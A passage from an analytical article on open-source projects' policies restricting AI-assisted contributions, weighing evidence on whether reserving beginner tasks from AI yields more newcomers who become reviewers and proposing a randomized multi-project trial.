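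Matplotlib's guide also rules out using AI to solve problems that a contributor couldn't solve alone. This rule makes sense if the aim is to train reviewers, but it would exclude LLVM's non-programmer, whose knowledge as a user might still be valuable. A project could ask such a person to report bugs, test fixes or explain what users need, and leave the code to someone else.

### Whether the measures produce more reviewers

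Nobody seems to have shown that any of these measures makes newcomers stay longer or turns more of them into reviewers. Savva's study covers events only up to when LLVM adopted its policy. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear how blocking people or restricting newcomers affects legitimate contributors, and they plan to investigate.

Hora and colleagues describe one encouraging study, in which Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 AI policies. After adopting a policy, projects had more maintainer involvement, more disclosure of AI use and richer review discussions. Richer discussions could help newcomers learn, but Hora and colleagues don't say in their summary whether more newcomers became reviewers.

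The rules are also too new for anyone to count the long-term contributors who joined under them. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026.

Even after three years, the effect of reserving tasks would be hard to detect. If each of the six projects with such a rule gets about seven newcomers a year through labelled issues, as in Hoshikawa's sample of popular projects, that makes 42 people in a year. At the three-year retention rate Bao and colleagues found, only two or three of them would stay. If the rule doubled that number to five, nobody could confidently distinguish the increase from chance.

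A project could get an answer sooner by randomly choosing which of its beginner tasks to close to AI. It could then compare the closed and open tasks by how many newcomers tried them, how much of the review those newcomers took part in and how well they understood the code afterwards. Each project has so few newcomers that dozens would probably have to run the trial together.
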